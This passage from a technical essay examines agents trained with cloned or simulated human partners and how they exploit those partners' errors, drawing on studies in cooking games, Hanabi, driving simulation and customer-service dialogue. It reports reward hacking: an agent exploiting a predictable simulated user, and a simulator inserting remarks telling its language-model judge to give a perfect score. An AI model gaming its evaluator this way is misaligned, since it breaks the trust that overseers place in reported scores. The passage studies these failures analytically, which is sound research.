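In this example, all 20 agents are equally good, so the selection does no harm beyond the misleading score. Selection can even help when the agents differ. Suppose their true returns also vary with a standard deviation of 10, independently of the errors. The winner's score is then on average about 26 points above the mean of all the agents, but its true return is only about 13 points above the mean, so the laboratory gets a better agent than average but overestimates its advantage.

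The outcome is worse if the clone's scores have larger errors for unconventional agents, which is likely when the clone has seen only ordinary play. Suppose ten conventional agents would each score 100 points with people, and the clone's errors for them have a standard deviation of 2. Ten unconventional agents would each score 90 with people, but the errors for them have a standard deviation of 20. The best conventional agent will score about 103 with the clone, and the best unconventional one about 121. Choosing the agent with the highest score will select an unconventional one about 95% of the time, and that agent will score 10 points less with people than a conventional one would.

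### Simulated users in LOGIGEN

The same pattern appears in conversational agents. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to handle requests such as changing an order or booking a business trip. A simulated user states what they want, answers questions and reacts to suggestions, while the agent looks up and edits records in a database. The reward depends on how close the final database is to the correct one, with deductions for breaking the company's rules. No judge rates the conversation, so an agent can't earn points just by sounding convincing.

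Zeng and colleagues mostly study how to generate such tasks, but one of their experiments tests what they call user-simulator hacking. They used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a subset of their tasks, without first training it on worked examples, as they did their main agents. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose language model, played the user at a temperature of 0.1 in one condition and 1.0 in the other.

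At a temperature of 1.0, a language model picks each word with the probability it assigns to that word. A temperature of 0.1 raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the tenth power, so a 60–40 preference between two words becomes about 58 to 1. The low-temperature user therefore responds to the same message in nearly the same way each time, and an agent that finds a phrase for drawing out a useful hint can reliably reuse it.

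Zeng and colleagues then took the agents from different points in training and tested them on τ²-Bench, a set of customer service tasks, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the user.

| | User at temperature 0.1 in training | User at temperature 1.0 in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Higher, and leveled off sooner | Lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | High throughout, no decline | No decline |
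| Test with GPT-4.1 | Rose, then fell; on retail tasks it peaked around steps 600–700 and dropped sharply | Stable or improving, and eventually ahead of the other agent |

After step 700, the low-temperature agent became worse with the unfamiliar user but not with DeepSeek-V3.2. This suggests that it had come to depend on how DeepSeek-V3.2 behaves at a low temperature, since a general breakdown in training would have made it worse with both users.

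The rise and fall also differs from the corridor example, in which the agent gets worse with people from the first update. An agent that starts out incompetent can learn many things that help with any user, such as how to look up an order or which refunds the rules allow. Once it has learned most of them, a larger share of any further improvement has to come from adapting to the particular user it trains with. The training reward keeps rising or stays high either way, so only the test with a different user showed the peak.

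The experiment is limited as evidence about clones because Zeng and colleagues prompted their simulated user instead of fitting it to recordings of people. The unfamiliar test partner, GPT-4.1, was also a language model, so a drop with it need not mean an equal drop with people. The results are scores, which do not show which phrases or habits the agent relied on. Zeng and colleagues' explanation, that the agent learned to draw extra hints and favorable replies from a predictable user, is plausible. But the agent might instead have lost skills it no longer needed with that user, which would be passive reliance rather than active steering.

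In a later paper, *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to mode collapse, the tendency of a language model to give a few typical responses far more often than a varied group of people would. They found that an agent trained with one such simulator exploits the simulator's most common behavior and does poorly with unfamiliar simulators and real users. Two methods of varying the simulated users raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9% and 14%, and the gains with real users were similar.

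Fitting the simulator to people also seems to help. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations, then refined it with reinforcement learning on 13 patterns of realistic user behavior. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and did so with all nine user models that neither group had trained with. All nine were still simulated, and because the training combined several components, the result doesn't isolate the effect of imitating people.

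## Reactions the cloned human lacks

People respond to how a partner treats them. They lose patience with a cook who keeps pushing in, and they gradually learn to make use of a helpful one. A clone can miss such reactions because it has no memory, because its training data lack the behavior that would provoke them, or because it predicts each action from the person's own previous action and not the partner's behavior. An agent that trains with it loses no reward for being rude or slow, and gains none for help that a person would take a while to notice.

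### No memory of the agent's habits

The standard Overcooked clones see only the current state of the kitchen. Suppose an agent and its partner meet at the pot ten times in a game, and they earn 10 points per meeting if the agent takes turns. If the agent cuts in, they earn 12 points when the partner gives way and 4 when the partner does not. A human partner gives way twice and then stops. The clone gives way all ten times, because recorded players seldom cut in more than once and it has learned only how people respond the first time.

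The agent could also leave onions on the counter for its partner. This earns 14 points when the partner picks them up and 6 when the partner does not. A person learns to pick them up after three tries, while the clone picks them up 20% of the time, no matter how often the agent has left them there.

| Agent's policy | Return with the clone | Return with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Takes turns | 100 | 100 |
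| Always cuts in | 120 | 56 |
| Leaves onions on the counter | 76 | 116 |

Training with this clone produces the agent that always cuts in, which is the worst of the three for a human partner. The agent also never learns the best policy, which is to leave onions out for its partner, because the clone never adapts its behavior to anticipate them.

The clone in this example may perfectly predict how a person responds to a first cut-in, but it responds to every later cut-in as if it were the first. The agent's best move for a single cut-in is therefore its best move for all ten. With a person, the agent would have to weigh each gain against its effect on the rest of the game.

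A clone can also have some memory but too little. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025), a study of simulated traffic, used cloned drivers that received only the last second of each scene. A driver may react differently to a car that has tailgated them for half a minute than to one that has just come up behind them, but the two situations look nearly the same in one second of history.

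### Provocations missing from the data

A longer memory helps only if the recordings show how people react. If the recorded players never cut in, the clone has to extrapolate its reaction from other situations, and the agent trains on that reaction. The agent learns to cut in if the clone happens to wait, but if the clone happens to push back harder than a person would, the agent learns to stay away from the pot even when a person would have let it through.

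Recordings of ordinary play are especially likely to lack strong reactions. If people reliably punish some behavior, others learn to avoid it, so the punishment rarely appears in the data.

Driving simulators have the same problem. To test a planner, the program that chooses a self-driving car's path, developers train a model to continue scenes from recorded traffic and let it drive the surrounding cars. The recordings show how other drivers responded to the recorded car's path, but a planner will often choose a different one.

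In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how simulated cars react when a self-driving car departs from its recorded path. They gave the self-driving car a new path in each of 2,636 recorded scenes, such as a lane change, a different turn or an unexpected stop. They checked the paths by hand and kept those that called for a reaction but left the other cars a reasonable way to avoid a collision. They then simulated eight seconds of traffic and counted the surrounding cars that hit the self-driving car and were at fault.

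When the surrounding cars repeated their recorded movements, there were 0.98 such collisions per scene. SMART, a model that imitates recorded drivers and won a 2024 traffic simulation competition, reduced this to 0.14. So it had learned to react to some extent, but it still caused about one collision in every seven scenes.

When SMART also controlled the self-driving car, it caused only 0.0125 collisions per scene. This elevenfold difference overstates how much the reactions matter, because a model that controls every car can coordinate them all, and the self-driving car no longer takes the awkward path. Comparing SMART with an older model, MTR, is more informative. MTR caused six times as many collisions as SMART when each controlled every car, but almost the same number (0.146 per scene) when the self-driving car followed its own path. In that second setting, SMART's much better imitation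 of recorded traffic reduced near misses by about a third but hardly reduced collisions.

The choice of traffic model also affects how well a planner scores. Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners among SMART cars and among cars that follow simple rules. The rule-based cars respond to the vehicle ahead but cannot see neighboring lanes, so they ignore a planner that is trying to change lanes, or brake too hard if it merges anyway. Nearly all scores fell when SMART cars replaced the rule-based ones, which means the rule-based traffic had overstated the planners' performance. But many planners improved in lane changes and turns, where the rule-based traffic had understated their ability to interact with drivers who respond.

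*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that had learned to drive among copies of itself. On 1,000 busy scenes, it scored 59.5 out of 100 among copies of itself, 48.5 among SMART cars and 38.8 among cars that repeated recorded movements. It caused the most collisions among the replayed cars, which never yield. Although the planner had trained without a clone, it had come to depend on other cars' reactions in the same way. The opposite dependence also occurs. According to *CaRL* (2025), planners that had learned by imitation in traffic that never reacts had difficulty when other cars reacted.

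### Causal confusion

Giving a clone more history to fix the memory problem can make the clone worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this effect. A causally confused policy relies on something that accompanies the person's actions in the recordings but does not cause them.

Cloned models often learn to repeat the person's previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. People usually continue what they are doing. Suppose a player repeats the previous action on 95% of recorded steps. A clone that always repeats the previous action is right 95% of the time while ignoring the partner. It is wrong on the 5% of steps where the player does something new, which include most of the moments when the player reacts to the partner.

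This clone scores well in validation on recorded games because the previous action it sees there always comes from a real person who was responding to their partner. In actual play, the previous action is the clone's own, so if it is walking toward the pot, it keeps walking, and if it is standing still, it keeps standing, whatever the agent does. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023) describes the same pattern of low error on recorded data and poor performance once the policy acts on its own.

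An agent trained with a clone that does not react to it learns that it cannot influence its partner. It treats the clone as a moving obstacle and has no reason to signal, or to clear a path and wait for the clone to use it. If the clone always walks on, the agent may become too timid and step aside for people who would have been happy to wait. If the clone often stands still, the agent may learn to walk around its partner and do the work alone.

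One remedy is to find out what the person's actions really depend on. De Haan and colleagues do this by letting the policy act in the environment or by asking the expert what to do. Pfrommer and colleagues instead vary the starting state of episodes, which requires no expert. They demonstrate this on two simple control tasks. The copycat paper's method needs only recordings because it assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue.

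### Simulated customers and real ones

A language model that plays a user can read the whole conversation, so a lack of memory is less of a problem. But developers usually train these models to be helpful assistants, and the models stay agreeable when they play a customer. The study by Zhou and colleagues, in which people and simulators played the same customers, measures how far this behavior departs from that of people. Zhou and colleagues gave each of 31 simulators a score from 0 to 100 for its likeness to people. The score is the average of six parts:

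- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- how much information the customer gives and when
- questions and expressions of doubt
- reactions to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan
- how closely the agent's success rate matches its rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty
- how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings

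The first four parts compare how often people and simulators do certain things. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

200 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Groups of people also differ from one another, and comparing them gives an overall score of 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

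The four fine-tuned simulators did worse, with scores of 67.2, 62.0, 59.8 and 46.9. UserLM-8B, which scored 62.0, was trained on real users' messages and is the closest of the four to a strict clone. It scored 80.0 for reactions to errors, but only 30.8 for style and 50.8 for how it gave information. It also sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

Prompted simulators made the agent's job easier than people did. People often wrote fragments and gave details only when the agent asked, and 29.0% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one airline task, the booking turned out to be for a different trip. The human customer bluntly refused to confirm the changes and kept repeating that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologized and asked the agent to add three bags to the booking anyway. These differences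 help explain why the agent succeeded up to 14 percentage points more often with simulators than with people.

The study does not show how much of that difference comes from weak reactions to errors, since the simulators also gave more information up front. The reaction score is also a rough measure. It counts certain words in all the customer's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. A simulator that complained at random could therefore get full marks if it complained as often as people do. On this measure the best simulators came fairly close to people, with GPT-5.1 at 88.1 and people at 93.5.

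Asking a simulator to be more difficult did not work well. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its reaction score fell from 73.6 to 50.1 and its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. It also showed emotion less often.

Zhou and colleagues did not test the effect of training with such an undemanding simulator, but a small example shows what it could be. Suppose an assistant may ask up to five questions before it acts, and each answer makes success more likely. The simulated user answers every question, while a person has a 10% chance of giving up at each one.

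| Questions asked | Success with the simulated user | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% |
| 2 | 70% | 57% |
| 3 | 75% | 55% |
| 4 | 78% | 51% |
| 5 | 80% | 47% |

Training with the simulated user teaches the assistant to ask five questions, although two would be best for people. The assistant becomes slow because it is never penalized for being slow.

A simulated user that expressed annoyance would change what the agent learns only if the annoyance affected the reward. The automatic reward in the customer service tasks depends on the final state of the database, and people's ratings of the agent's efficiency and overall performance were nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1. Replacing this reward with a simulated customer's ratings may not help much, because they tend to be lenient. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did by 18% of the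 rating scale.

### Simulators built to react

Several research groups published more realistic simulators in 2026. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports that a rule-based planner had about 70% fewer collisions with surrounding cars in the new traffic simulator than in Nexus, an earlier learned simulator.

For conversation, *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets and refined it on tests of human-like behavior. The model's reaction score in the customer service study was 93.2, almost the same as people's, although its training data contained no conversations of this kind. Its overall score was still slightly below that of DeepSeek-V3.1, which more closely matched people's ratings and the agent's success rates. Matching how often people complain was evidently not enough to make the agent succeed as often as it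 does with people.

Training a simulator by reinforcement learning can also create new errors. In one OdysSim task, a language model judged simulated social interactions, and the simulator learned to insert remarks into the dialogue saying that the relationship deserved a perfect score. It did this in 20–25% of conversations until the researchers added a detector and a penalty.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, fine-tuned a user simulator on real users' messages, then rewarded it for conveying the whole task and for being classified as a real user by a second model trained to tell real users from simulated ones. They retrained the second model every 25 steps because, when that model was left fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to pass as real by writing fewer but longer messages. In the final tests, 46.2% of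 the simulator's conversations were both natural and faithful to the task, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations.

However, the second model read only the user's messages, so it could not check whether a complaint followed a mistake or whether a natural-sounding reply ignored one. When it could also read the assistant's messages, it identified every simulated conversation from the assistant's writing style.

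In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the assistant's side of the conversation into account. A language model judges the simulated reply against the real user's, given the conversation so far and the user's earlier behavior, and the simulator's reward is higher the more its reply seems to be the real one. In chat conversations, human judges took the simulated reply for the real one 57% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the simulator may have learned to match what people expect a human reply to look like. Each simulated reply continued a real conversation, so the test covers reactions to what assistants did in the recordings, but not to habits an agent might develop while training with the simulator.

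## Why small human datasets make it worse

A smaller set of human games leaves out more of the situations that an agent can create. In those situations, the clone's behavior depends less on how people play than on its developers' choices, such as the network's starting weights and input features.

### How much a small dataset leaves out

Carroll and colleagues had about 16 joint games per Overcooked layout and set half of them aside. Each clone therefore had about eight games by at most 16 people to learn from, and 15% of that data went to validation. A situation that comes up in one game in ten has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of never appearing in eight games. For a situation that comes up in one game in a hundred, the chance is 92%. If one player in 20 has a habit, such as always waiting at the pot, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 players has it.

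Recordings also tend to leave out games that went badly. Carroll and colleagues discarded Overcooked games in which two people together earned less than roughly what one person could have earned alone. Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi dataset contains no games in which a team lost all three lives and scored zero. But clones make mistakes that lead to such games, and the data contain little evidence of how people would try to save them.

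In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured which parts of human play a small dataset preserves. For each card played in Hanabi, they calculated how likely the play was to fail given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. They compared this with how often such plays failed. Players who share conventions fail much less often than the literal calculation predicts.

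They trained a clone on 1,700 of the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues had released. It lost all three lives in every game with itself, so they paired it with a strong AI agent instead. The clone had learned the most common convention of playing the newest card right after a color hint touches it. Its failure rate on those plays was 59.9 percentage points below the literal prediction, a larger gap than the 51 to 52 points for human players.

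The clone did not learn people's rare conventions. In about 1% of the recorded plays, people played their newest card though no hint had touched it, and they did this successfully because they could infer the card from other hints. Their failure rate was 37.2 points below the literal prediction. The clone's was 32.0 points above it, and 95.5% of its plays of this kind failed. Some of this may be due to the AI partner, which hints differently from people. But a clone of that AI agent's own play, trained on a similar number of games and tested with the same partner, did about as well as the literal prediction, so the partner can't explain all of the clone's failures.

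Fukushima and Puphal compared how strongly different conventions showed up in the AI agent's play and in clones of it. The correlation rose from 0.84 when the clones were trained on 1,858 games to 0.97 when they were trained on 20,000. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with larger human datasets.

### What fills the gaps

Many different networks can fit a small dataset equally well and still behave differently in situations outside it. Which of them training produces depends partly on the starting weights. Yang and colleagues compare these weights to a prior, an assumption about people that holds until data correct it. Random weights usually give all actions similar probabilities, which amounts to assuming that people act at random.

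Even the random seed used in training can change how a cloned model behaves. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up a ball by imitating human demonstrations. Four versions of one model learned from the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds. Their prediction errors on unseen demonstrations differed by about 1%, but the arm left its resting position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials.

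The clone treats an unfamiliar situation like a familiar one when their input features match. Carroll and colleagues chose their 64 features by hand because human data were scarce. Hand-chosen features help the clone generalize if people would also treat such situations alike, but that assumption comes from the developers' judgment, not from the recordings.

### A test with a known human

With real people, it is hard to tell how much of a clone's error comes from a lack of data. Yang and colleagues therefore used a simulated person whose behavior they knew exactly. At each step, it waits with 50% probability and otherwise takes the next action in a plan for the most convenient task. They chose the waiting rate to match real players.

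They recorded 40 games between two copies of the simulated person, each in a different kitchen, for a total of 32,000 actions. They then trained clones that received the full state of the kitchen (910 numbers) instead of hand-designed features. One clone started from random weights. Another started from the weights of a self-play agent that had practiced in about 1.5 million kitchens. A third started from the same agent's weights, but only its last layer was trained. They call the agent's weights an optimal behavior prior, because people usually act closer to optimally than to randomly.

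In five new kitchens, the clone that started from random weights earned no reward when it played with a copy of itself. It could begin a task, but it got stuck and never delivered a soup. The clones that started from the skilled agent delivered soups, and their scores were much closer to the simulated person's.

Yang and colleagues next trained agents with each clone and tested them with the simulated person. Agents trained with the zero-reward clone did worse than self-play agents. Agents trained with the other two clones were the best partners in almost all kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. All the agents started from the self-play weights, so training with the zero-reward clone made a competent agent a worse partner. The agent probably learned to work around a partner who never finishes anything, which works badly with someone who finishes tasks.

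Carroll and colleagues had found the opposite ranking in 2019, when agents trained with a clone outscored self-play agents when paired with real people. Their clones used the 64 features and covered one layout each, whereas the later clones had to handle any kitchen without those features. So even with similar amounts of data, whether a clone is better than no human data can depend on how it generalizes.

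The simulated person is essentially a competent cook that pauses a lot, which makes it a favorable test case for a skilled starting point. Yang and colleagues report similar results from preliminary experiments with two other simulated people, one of which made more mistakes in its movements and choice of tasks. They did not test their agents with real people.

### Why prediction loss did not reveal the problem

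Developers normally compare clones by validation loss, where lower is better. In the new kitchens, the clone that earned nothing had a loss of 1.60, slightly better than the two clones that could cook, which had losses of 1.70 and 1.61.

In the recordings of real players that Yang and colleagues used, about 40–65% of actions were "wait". A network with too little data to learn where people go can therefore still lower its loss by predicting "wait".

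Suppose a person waits on half of all steps. One clone assigns a probability of 70% to waiting and 6% to each of the other five actions, whatever is happening in the kitchen. A second clone assigns 50% to waiting, 40% to its favored move, and 2.5% to each of the remaining four actions. When the person acts, the second clone's favored move matches theirs only 40% of the time, because several routes to the pot are equally good.

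| Clone | Loss when the person waits | Loss when the person acts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the kitchen | 0.36 | 2.81 | 1.59 |
| Knows how to cook | 0.69 | 2.58 | 1.64 |

The clone that ignores the kitchen has the lower average loss, but if both clones sample their actions, it wanders at random while the other makes soup. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they split their losses in this way. On steps where the simulated person waited, the clone that started from random weights had a lower loss than even the simulated person's true probabilities would give.

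Splitting the loss by action takes little work and would catch this failure. Comparing the clone's score with human scores also helps, but Yang and colleagues caution that a clone could match them by memorizing the recorded games.

Cowling's robot arm failed in a similar way. One learning method had the lowest error on unseen demonstrations but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of the trials the arm never moved. The demonstrations began with a short idle period, but the demonstrator always moved eventually, so the validation data contained no example of an arm that never moved. When Cowling removed the idle period from the training data, success in matched models rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70. The validation results did not reflect this improvement. Comparisons between methods are imperfect because Cowling scored some of them on longer predictions than others.

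Loss can also be a bad guide to when to stop training. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a simulated robot to move a chess king. With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the robot never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but the success rate had risen to 10%. A developer who kept the version with the lowest loss, as is usual, would have kept one that could not do the task.

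### Small and large datasets in Hanabi

The Hanabi challenge of Dizdarević and colleagues allows a comparison between small and large datasets of real human play. From a full collection of 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, they released only 1,858 and 1,221 respectively. They trained their small-data agents on 1,000 games of each type and used the rest of the released games for validation. They tested every agent with the challenge's human models.

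| Agent | Human games in training | Two-player score | Three-player score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Clone refined by self-play | 1,000 | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | Not tested |

With the larger dataset, the best response to the clone scored about three points higher in two-player games and about seven points higher in three-player games. Off-belief learning, which uses no human games, trains an agent to take hints literally at first and then to infer more from them in stages. It beat the best response to the small-data clone. Small human datasets also helped little in three-player games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that Dizdarević and colleagues only prompted with the rules and the state of the game, scored 14.38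 over 100 of these games, more than either the small-data clone or the best response to it.

These scores are limited because the agents in the challenge don't understand their partners' conventions, not because the cards are hard to play. Agents that play with copies of themselves have averaged 24.65 in the two-player game, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025).

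Prediction loss was misleading here too. The plain small-data clones predicted human moves better than any other agent that stayed within the data limit, with losses of 0.86 and 0.70, but had the lowest scores. In the two-player game, the agent that used off-belief learning had a loss of 1.33 but scored almost ten times as much as the clone.

### How the evaluation partners were built

Plain clones were too fragile to serve as partners in the challenge, even with the full collection. In games with themselves, the two-player clones scored zero 11% and 18% of the time, and the three-player clones 76% and 66% of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues fixed this by regularized reinforcement learning, i.e. self-play with a penalty for departing from the clone's original choices. Training minimizes

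(1 − λ) · L_RL + λ · Σ_b Ĥ(b | s) · log(Ĥ(b | s) / π(b | s)).

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which favors actions that lead to higher scores. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original clone Ĥ and the refined policy π, where s includes what the player has seen so far. The divergence is zero if the two agree and grows large if π gives almost no probability to a move that is likely under Ĥ. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this penalty.

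This lets the clone practice in the situations its own mistakes create, which the recordings do not cover. Zero-score games fell to between 0.04% and 0.34%. With two players, the refined models still predicted 63% of human moves correctly, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the plain clones. With three players, they predicted about 44%, around 8 points less.

To see what the penalty does, Dizdarević and colleagues varied its weight while refining another two-player clone. Before refinement, that clone predicted 67.4% of human moves in the test games.

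| λ | Zero-score games out of 5,000 | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 143 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 247 | 43.3% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1,821 | 63.4% |
| 0.70 | 113 | 1,166 | 66.8% |

Without the penalty, the model stopped losing games but drifted from human conventions and coordinated poorly with the original clone. A very strong penalty preserved more of the clone's fragility. The final evaluation partners used penalty weights of 0.2 and 0.3 for two players, and 0.1 and 0.15 for three.

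The evaluation partners started out as clones of the full collection, which complicates the comparison between small and large datasets. An agent that trains with a full-data clone practices with a model similar to its test partner. If the collection gives both models the same error, the agent can exploit it in the test as well as in training. Its scores of 22.59 and 18.80 may therefore overstate how much the extra data would help with people. This problem should affect the small-data clones much less, because they share only about 1–2% of the partners' games. Off-belief learning has no such advantage, which makes its score of 21.04 more impressive. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between their human models and real people to future work.

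### What the remedies assume

Hand-built features, a skilled starting point and regularized refinement can make a clone more useful when human data are scarce. But each replaces the missing data with an assumption about people, and an agent that trains with the clone can exploit that assumption where it is wrong.

Developers who build a clone's features by hand assume that people respond only to what those features describe. For example, if the clone usually walks to the closest onion, an agent could draw it away from the pot by putting an onion down next to it. A real player who was about to serve a soup would probably ignore the onion. Developers can reduce this risk by adding features, but then the clone needs more data to learn how each one relates to what people do.

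Starting from a skilled agent assumes that people act roughly correctly in situations the data do not cover. Evidence from robotics suggests that this approach helps most when data are scarcest. Kripner and Straka trained a real robot arm on human demonstrations of chess moves, starting either from a general-purpose robot model or from one that had already been trained in simulation.

| Human demonstrations | General starting point | Starting point with simulated practice |
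|---|---|---|
| 32 | Never gripped the king | 7 of 25 trials succeeded |
| 128 | 2 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| 256 | 5 to 10 of 25 | 14 to 17 of 25 |

These trials measured whether the arm completed the task, not whether it behaved like a person. A skilled clone may handle unfamiliar situations better than a person would, so an agent that trains with it could leave a mess in the kitchen and rely on the clone to sort it out. The clone may also inherit the conventions of the skilled agent it started from. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents use only the top pot, while people used both. A clone that started from such an agent and had little data about the bottom pot might keep ignoring it, and an agent that trained with the clone would not learn to help there.

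Regularized refinement assumes that people avoid whatever makes a team of clones lose. This is reasonable for experienced Hanabi players, but the refined partners almost never lose all three lives, and real teams sometimes do. An agent that trains with such a partner can take risks with the last life because the partner will play safely. The penalty does little to keep the partner humanlike in unfamiliar situations, because it keeps the partner close to the original clone, whose actions there were already guesses.

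Refinement also cannot supply a convention that the clone never learned. A clone that practices with copies of itself learns which moves work with those copies, but people may have settled on different moves. In two-player games, refinement raised the small-data clones' score from 2.12 to 12.76 points, but off-belief learning still scored more than eight points higher.

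## How much of the loss with real people is exploitation

A lower score with people than in training does not prove that an agent exploited the clone it trained with. The agent may have learned its task badly, or it may fail in situations it never practiced. The 2019 Overcooked study by Carroll and colleagues contains examples of several such problems.

### Clone-trained agents in simulation

Carroll and colleagues compared three ways of training an agent. The first trained it with the clone, using the method described earlier, which Dizdarević and colleagues still used for Hanabi in 2025. The second used only self-play. In the third, population-based training, three agents practiced in all possible pairings, and the worst were replaced by copies of the better ones with slightly altered training settings. The comparison also included the clone itself as a fourth agent.

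Each agent played 400-step games with a second clone, fitted to the human games that the researchers had set aside. They averaged the scores over 100 games and five training seeds. For reference, they also trained an agent with the second clone, so that its training and test partners were the same.

The self-play and population agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the second clone they struggled to match even the plain clone. The clone-trained agent did better than both and came closer to the reference agent. Nestorov (2023), in *Cooperative AI for Overcooked*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, reran the experiment on two layouts and obtained these average scores with the second clone:

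| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Clone-trained | 119 | 143 |
| Plain clone | 127 | 59 |
| Population | 65 | 70 |
| Self-play | 68 | 57 |

The clone-trained agent outscored the self-play agent by about two and a half soups per game in Asymmetric Advantages and four in Coordination Ring. But in Asymmetric Advantages, the plain clone did slightly better than the agent trained with it. The population agents averaged 180 and 170 points with each other, so most of their loss came from the change of partner.

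Carroll and colleagues attribute the difference in score between the reference agent and the clone-trained agent to the inaccuracy of the training clone. But this difference can overstate how much that inaccuracy lowers scores with people, because the second clone is also an imperfect copy of people and the reference agent could exploit its mistakes. Suppose the reference agent scores 180 and the clone-trained agent 140, and 15 of the reference agent's points come from quirks of the second clone that people do not share. Then only 25 of the 40 points between them reflect knowledge that would help with a person.

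### The study with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one of the three trained agents. The clone-trained agent outscored the other two on three layouts and roughly matched the better of them on the remaining two.

The researchers used an analysis of variance, which tests whether average scores differ by more than chance would explain, accounting for the layout and which cook the person played. The agents' average scores differed significantly (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p ≈ .002). In pairwise comparisons, the clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01).

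On some layouts, people paired with the clone-trained agent scored significantly more than pairs of people did. As in Hanabi, an agent can be a very good partner even if it relies on some of the clone's mistakes. The scores for human pairs came from the first 400 steps of games that lasted about 1,200, so those players had no reason to rush a last soup before the cutoff. The researchers expect this to make little difference.

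The clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play was smaller with people than in simulation. A reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper pointed out that the error bars were clearly apart on only two layouts. The advantage likely shrank partly because people adapted to the self-play agents. In Cramped Room, for example, those agents always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even when someone was blocking it. People learned to keep out of the way, which the second clone could not do. The drop may therefore reflect better results for the self-play agents with people, and it does not measure how much the clone-trained agent exploited its clone.

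The result also depends on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 games, 15 of them with the clone-trained agent, mostly because the person just watched the agent or got in its way. They suspected these players were testing where the agent would break. With all games included, the clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). The overall difference between agents remained significant, though the reported F(2, 250) = 4.10 corresponds to p ≈ .018, not the p < .01 reported with it. Removing uncooperative players makes sense in a study of teamwork, but their games were the most likely to reveal behavior that works only with a clone.

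The study does not provide an exploitation gap. Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations, so their final simulation scores come from different agents than the ones people played with. The difference between those scores and the scores with people would reflect both the change of partner and the change of settings.

They attribute the clone-trained agent's weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the clones being very poor models of people on those layouts. Another possible reason in Forced Coordination is that it was the only layout without a self-play phase, so the agent never practiced with a partner more competent than the clone.

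### A planner with a slightly wrong model

On two layouts, Carroll and colleagues also tested agents that plan their actions by search instead of learning them. Given a model of its partner, such an agent can search for a nearly optimal sequence of actions from any state, so its failures cannot come from poor training or a lack of practice in unusual situations.

The planner did well when it played with the same clone it used as its model. When it planned for the training clone but played with the second one, it often ended up in the endless loops described earlier, although both clones came from the same pool of players. Its average score fell far below that of a planner with the correct model.

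Suppose the planner and its partner meet head-on, and the planner's model predicts that the partner will step aside. The partner waits instead, and so does the planner. Nothing in the kitchen has changed and the planner does not correct its model after a failed prediction, so it makes the same prediction and waits again.

The planner's choices depend on the clone's errors, so its loss counts as exploitation under the definition given earlier. But the experiment is weak evidence of how large such losses would be with people. To keep the search manageable, the researchers made both clones always take their most probable action. This allowed a single disagreement to last for the rest of the game, which probably wouldn't happen with a person. The researchers also played only 100 steps and multiplied the scores by four, which could magnify the effect of an early loop.

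### Four causes of a low score with people

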